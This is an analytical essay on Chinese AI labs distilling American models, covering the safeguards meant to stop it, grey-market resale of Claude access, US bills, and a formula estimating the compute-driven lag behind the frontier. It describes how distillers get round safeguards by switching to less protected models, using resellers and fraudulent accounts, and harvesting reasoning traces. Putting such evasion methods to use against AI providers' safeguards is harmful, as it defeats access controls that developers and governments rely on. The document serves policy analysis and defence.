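The account of Moonshot matches a case Anthropic had described in September. Z.ai first tried to distil Fable's cyber abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American developer's model, which it judged less well protected. The two reports suggest that safeguards slow a distiller down, but that it can then turn to the least protected model that is good enough.

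The delay is harder to interpret. A single unnamed person attributed it partly to the safeguards, so nobody can say whether they delayed the model by a week or three months. Z.ai has also been moving work to a new data centre with Chinese chips, which could easily delay a model of this size. The threatened loss of rented compute further complicates matters for both companies. Moonshot's switch doesn't necessarily break any rules, since Google and Meta have both released open and closed models.

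DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that losing distillation completely would increase their lag behind the best American models from between three and six months to nine, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). That would mean distillation shortens DeepSeek's lag by three to six months. The researchers are well placed to judge, but this is a leaked forecast about a complete cut-off that has not happened. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing distillation would be only a temporary setback. It would affect independent start-ups most, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

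### Refusing customers and hiding the reasoning

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since September 2025 it has also refused companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it does not serve. The rule has the same weakness as the ownership tests for chips, because a company with a large Chinese minority shareholder can still be a customer. It also excludes firms that have never trained a model. For example, a Chinese-owned carmaker's software team in Germany loses a coding assistant, even though the risk that it would have distilled Claude was probably tiny.

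The refusals have created a large grey market. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China among the buyers, who may pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. A company can therefore obtain Claude's answers without holding an account, and Anthropic says SenseTime did so.

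Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. Checking everyone would catch more, but in her Senate testimony, Helen Toner of CSET described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use (Toner, 2026). Universal checks would lock out a student who can't produce the right document, and a well-funded company could still keep trying.

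Developers can also show less of the reasoning, which is the most useful part for a student model. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic restricted new accounts' ability to change earlier parts of a conversation. Showing less also hinders honest users, because programmers have less information when an answer is wrong and outside researchers have less reasoning to study. Final answers remain useful for training, particularly in coding, where a program can test whether they work.

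Because distillers move between providers, sharing information may help more than adding another safeguard at a single company. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. If Google and Meta act on them, Moonshot's new sources could also become harder to use. But no arrangement among American companies covers the open models that Moonshot can download. Lambert argues that as open models improve, developers need GPT or Claude less as teachers.

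### Washington's response so far

In a policy memorandum on 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information with companies, help develop good practice and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed that the government had committed only to exploring measures. Osmonbekov notes that export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) doubts that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are enough against organised campaigns.

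| Measure | What it would do | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Assess campaigns, publish a list of those responsible, authorise sanctions | House committee approved it 43 to 0 in April |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Deter foreign actors from extracting American models' capabilities | Introduced on 5 August and sent to the Senate Banking Committee |
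| Bill on guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency | Produce federal guidance on distillation | Announced in October |

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out the House bill's provisions, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* gives the committee vote. The Senate bill's status comes from the official U.S. Congress record for the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes the third proposal. All three bills, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse in January if they have not passed.

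The Center for Data Innovation supports the House bill but thinks its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on terms-of-service violations. Companies write those terms and can change them at will, so a developer could widen the conduct that exposes a foreign competitor to sanctions. A definition based on fraud or on evading access controls would avoid this problem and still cover most of what Anthropic alleges.

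Officials could act without a new law by putting the companies on the Entity List. In June the Commerce Department was reportedly about to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing. As of mid-October it had listed none over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A listing might not achieve much. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, yet Anthropic dates Z.ai's distillation campaign to the summer of 2026.

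The Commerce Department also tried a much blunter measure, a licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that kept customers from using the models at all for part of June 2026. Uren thinks this probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because it shut out nearly everyone else. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the requirement.

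## How far can other inputs make up for missing chips?

A developer short of chips can learn from a stronger model's answers, read its competitors' papers and hire their staff. This lowers the compute it needs, but it still has to run experiments and train the model. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, can copy a good deal from others but still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

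A company with money can buy compute only if someone is allowed to sell it, and most Chinese AI companies have less money than their American rivals. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the AI revenue of six leading Chinese companies at about $11 billion a year, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the Chinese companies would therefore have fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls.

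### Turning a chip shortage into months

Effective compute is hardware compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method produces the same model with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and 1,000 chips now do the work of 2,000.

Suppose a leader has *R* times as much hardware as a follower. Both sides' hardware grows *g*-fold a year, and better methods, which reach both at once, raise efficiency *a*-fold a year. Effective compute then grows (*a* × *g*)-fold a year on both sides. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *L* years, when that growth has made up for the shortage:

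(*a* × *g*)^*L* = *R*, so *L* = ln *R* ÷ (ln *a* + ln *g*).

With *R* = 10, *a* = 3 and *g* = 4, the lag is

ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years,

or about 11 months. In the other direction, a lag of seven months implies that *R* is 12^(7/12), or about 4.

The lag stays constant as long as *R* does, so a company with a tenth of the chips doesn't necessarily fall further behind each year. Halving the follower's compute adds ln 2 ÷ ln 12 years, or 3.3 months, to the lag, however far behind it already was. Slower progress on both sides makes the lag longer, because the follower takes more time to make the same progress.

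### What are the current values?

Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI finds slower growth worldwide, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. The eight-month halving that Epoch AI found in 2024 corresponds to *a* = 2.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four or five by comparing models' scores with their training compute, but its uncertainty ranges run from one or two up to ten. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a far higher figure for the fall in compute needed to match an existing capability, which is the right quantity for a follower.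 However, some of the post's comparisons start with xAI's Grok models, which used a lot of compute for what they could do, so part of the saving may reflect xAI's inefficiency rather than algorithmic progress. The post's author replies that the compute needed also falls steeply in comparisons without Grok.

Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which makes *R* 7.2. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. On ChinaTalk's central estimates, these add about 56 per cent to the compute inside China, which would lower *R* to about 4.6. The gap between individual companies can be much larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

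The table gives the lag in months.

| Assumptions | *R* = 10 | *R* = 7.2 (chips in each country) | *R* = 4.6 (with rented chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 3, *g* = 4 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| *a* = 4.5, *g* = 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| *a* = 4.5, *g* = 2.5 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| *a* = 60, *g* = 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

All these figures assume that algorithms spread freely, although American laboratories keep many of theirs secret. If methods reach the follower *d* years late, the lag becomes

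*L* = (ln *R* + *d* × ln *a*) ÷ (ln *a* + ln *g*).

With the values from the first row, a six-month delay adds 2.7 months. Secrecy therefore helps the leader, but by less than the length of the delay, because the follower's hardware keeps growing while it waits. Hiring an engineer who knows the methods would shorten *d*.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its capability index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

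The formula gives a lag of seven months for *R* = 4.6, but no developer trains a model on a whole country's chips. The formula fits less well when comparing individual models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 after training it with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, used 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 16 times as many. With *R* = 16, the formula gives a lag of 13 months. The actual lag on the index was about seven months, because OpenAI's o3 had passed K2 Thinking's score in April.

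The measured gap also depends on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, using tests it had committed to before seeing the results, including some that were not public. On CAISI's scale, the odds of solving a task were about 14 times higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than for V4 Pro. If V4 Pro solves one task in five, GPT-5.5 should solve nearly four in five.

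CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as an American model from six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were about four months behind.

Moonshot's October release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, looks even closer to the frontier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts it 93 days behind one American model on another index. But K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index, so it probably trails the frontier by more than 93 days.

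Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at around 3 per cent. These percentages are a poor guide to how far behind China is in time, because two models can score almost the same on an easy test and far apart on a hard one. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 98 and 99 per cent on one set of school mathematics problems, but 42 and 78 per cent on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language.

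### Why isn't the gap wider?

Rented compute could account for about two months, the difference between *R* = 7.2 and *R* = 4.6 in the first row of the table. Smuggled chips also reduce *R* if the trade statistics behind the 10 per cent figure miss them.

Distillation could account for more. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size after training on a sixth as much text, although distillation was only part of its recipe. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, the lag at *R* = 10 falls from 11 months to

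12 × ln(10 ÷ 3) ÷ ln 12 ≈ 6 months.

That saving of about five months is within the three to six that DeepSeek's researchers reportedly expected to lose without distillation.

Good engineering also helps. Moonshot improved its best model within three months by training K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, rather than training a new model from scratch. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China's open ecosystem helps its developers innovate close to the frontier with limited compute, because wide use of their models leads to improvements, which lead to more use. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But American developers can learn from open models too.

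These explanations cannot all apply in full. With *R* = 4.6 and a threefold saving from distillation, the lag would be about two months, much shorter than the lag CAISI measured. Distillation may save less than that, American methods may reach Chinese developers late, or the best Chinese developers may control a smaller share of China's chips than the leading American developers do of America's.

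### Better algorithms help the leader too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling compute requirements. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets each developer reach higher performance with the compute it already has. If efficiency doubles, a company with 1,000 chips can train a model that used to take 2,000, and a company with 10,000 can train one that would have taken 20,000, which perhaps nobody had trained before.

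A large compute investor can therefore stay ahead while its older capabilities spread. Its practical advantage may still shrink if more compute brings diminishing returns, or if an older model is good enough for the job. The companies with the most compute will likewise usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and governments then have limited time to prepare before others catch up.

Epoch AI researchers cited by Stewart found that the cost to users of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Work that cost $1,000 one year would cost about $77 the next. Chip controls can delay when China gets a capability, but falling costs make it unlikely that they can keep it out permanently.

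The performance effect may be stronger than the simple formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the past gains in training efficiency that it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design that processed text one word at a time. The other was a better division of compute between making the model larger and giving it more text. Both save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

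If better methods are 1.5 times as efficient at the leader's scale as at the follower's, a tenfold hardware gap becomes a 15-fold gap in effective compute. If total effective compute still grows 12-fold a year, the follower's lag rises from 11 months to 13. The 88 per cent figure depends on extrapolation. Both changes also predate the reasoning models that have driven much recent progress, so newer methods may behave differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, because the data is too limited to test this.

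### The case that the controls failed

Critics argue that a shortage of chips simply forced Chinese engineers to use them better, and they can point to two Chinese models. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

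But DeepSeek still relied on American chips. It trained V3, the base model for R1, on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. That is a good argument against BIS's first thresholds, but it doesn't show that limiting compute is useless.

DeepSeek's efficiency was also less exceptional than it looked. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2023. Two years later, an updated V3 scored higher on Epoch AI's index after 3.4 × 10²⁴. That is a yearly improvement of at least

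√(21 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 2.5-fold,

since V3 was the better model. The general trend was already about that fast. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them.

K3 was weaker in some important areas than its coding results suggest. In a simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a separate test of 41 tasks, K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the best models did so in about 20. Moonshot also relied on rented foreign compute and allegedly on Claude's answers. K3 is therefore better evidence that the controls had gaps than that Chinese engineers no longer need advanced chips.

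### The case that they worked

Supporters of the controls can quote Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers took up most of its compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, warned that month that the gap with the US "may in fact be widening". His company had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, so he had little commercial reason to understate its position. But his argument was mainly about strong American models that their developers had not released, so it doesn't show that the controls caused the gap.

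China's own chipmakers are unlikely to fill the shortage soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so without foreign memory Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-weight model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If so, Chinese hardware can already train large models, but China still can't make enough of it to match American supply.

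The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* overstates Huawei's weakness when it claims that a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring the company to half of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei now makes only 1 per cent as much as Nvidia, a hundredfold increase would match Nvidia's current output. The article's estimate of the effect of looser controls is more useful. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The H200s would roughly double that and, by the formula, shorten the developers' lag by about 3.5 months.

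How large the lag would have been without any controls is much harder to establish, because Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, and because American companies also had far more money. The Next Web puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. If the controls have halved the compute Chinese developers would otherwise have had, they account for about three months of the lag, and if they have cut it to a quarter, they account for nearly seven months.

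The lag also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. Stewart cites an estimate that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once if the agents were based on frontier models. If a tenth of those chips were in China, China could run 3 to 17 million. Chinese developers can partly compensate by using models that need less compute. The same worldwide supply of chips could run almost two billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

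The number of copies could eventually affect the lag. Epoch AI expects AI to speed up AI research considerably within a few years, and a company with more chips can run more copies of its AI to do that research. Its methods would then improve faster than its competitors', and the lag could grow even if *R* stayed the same.
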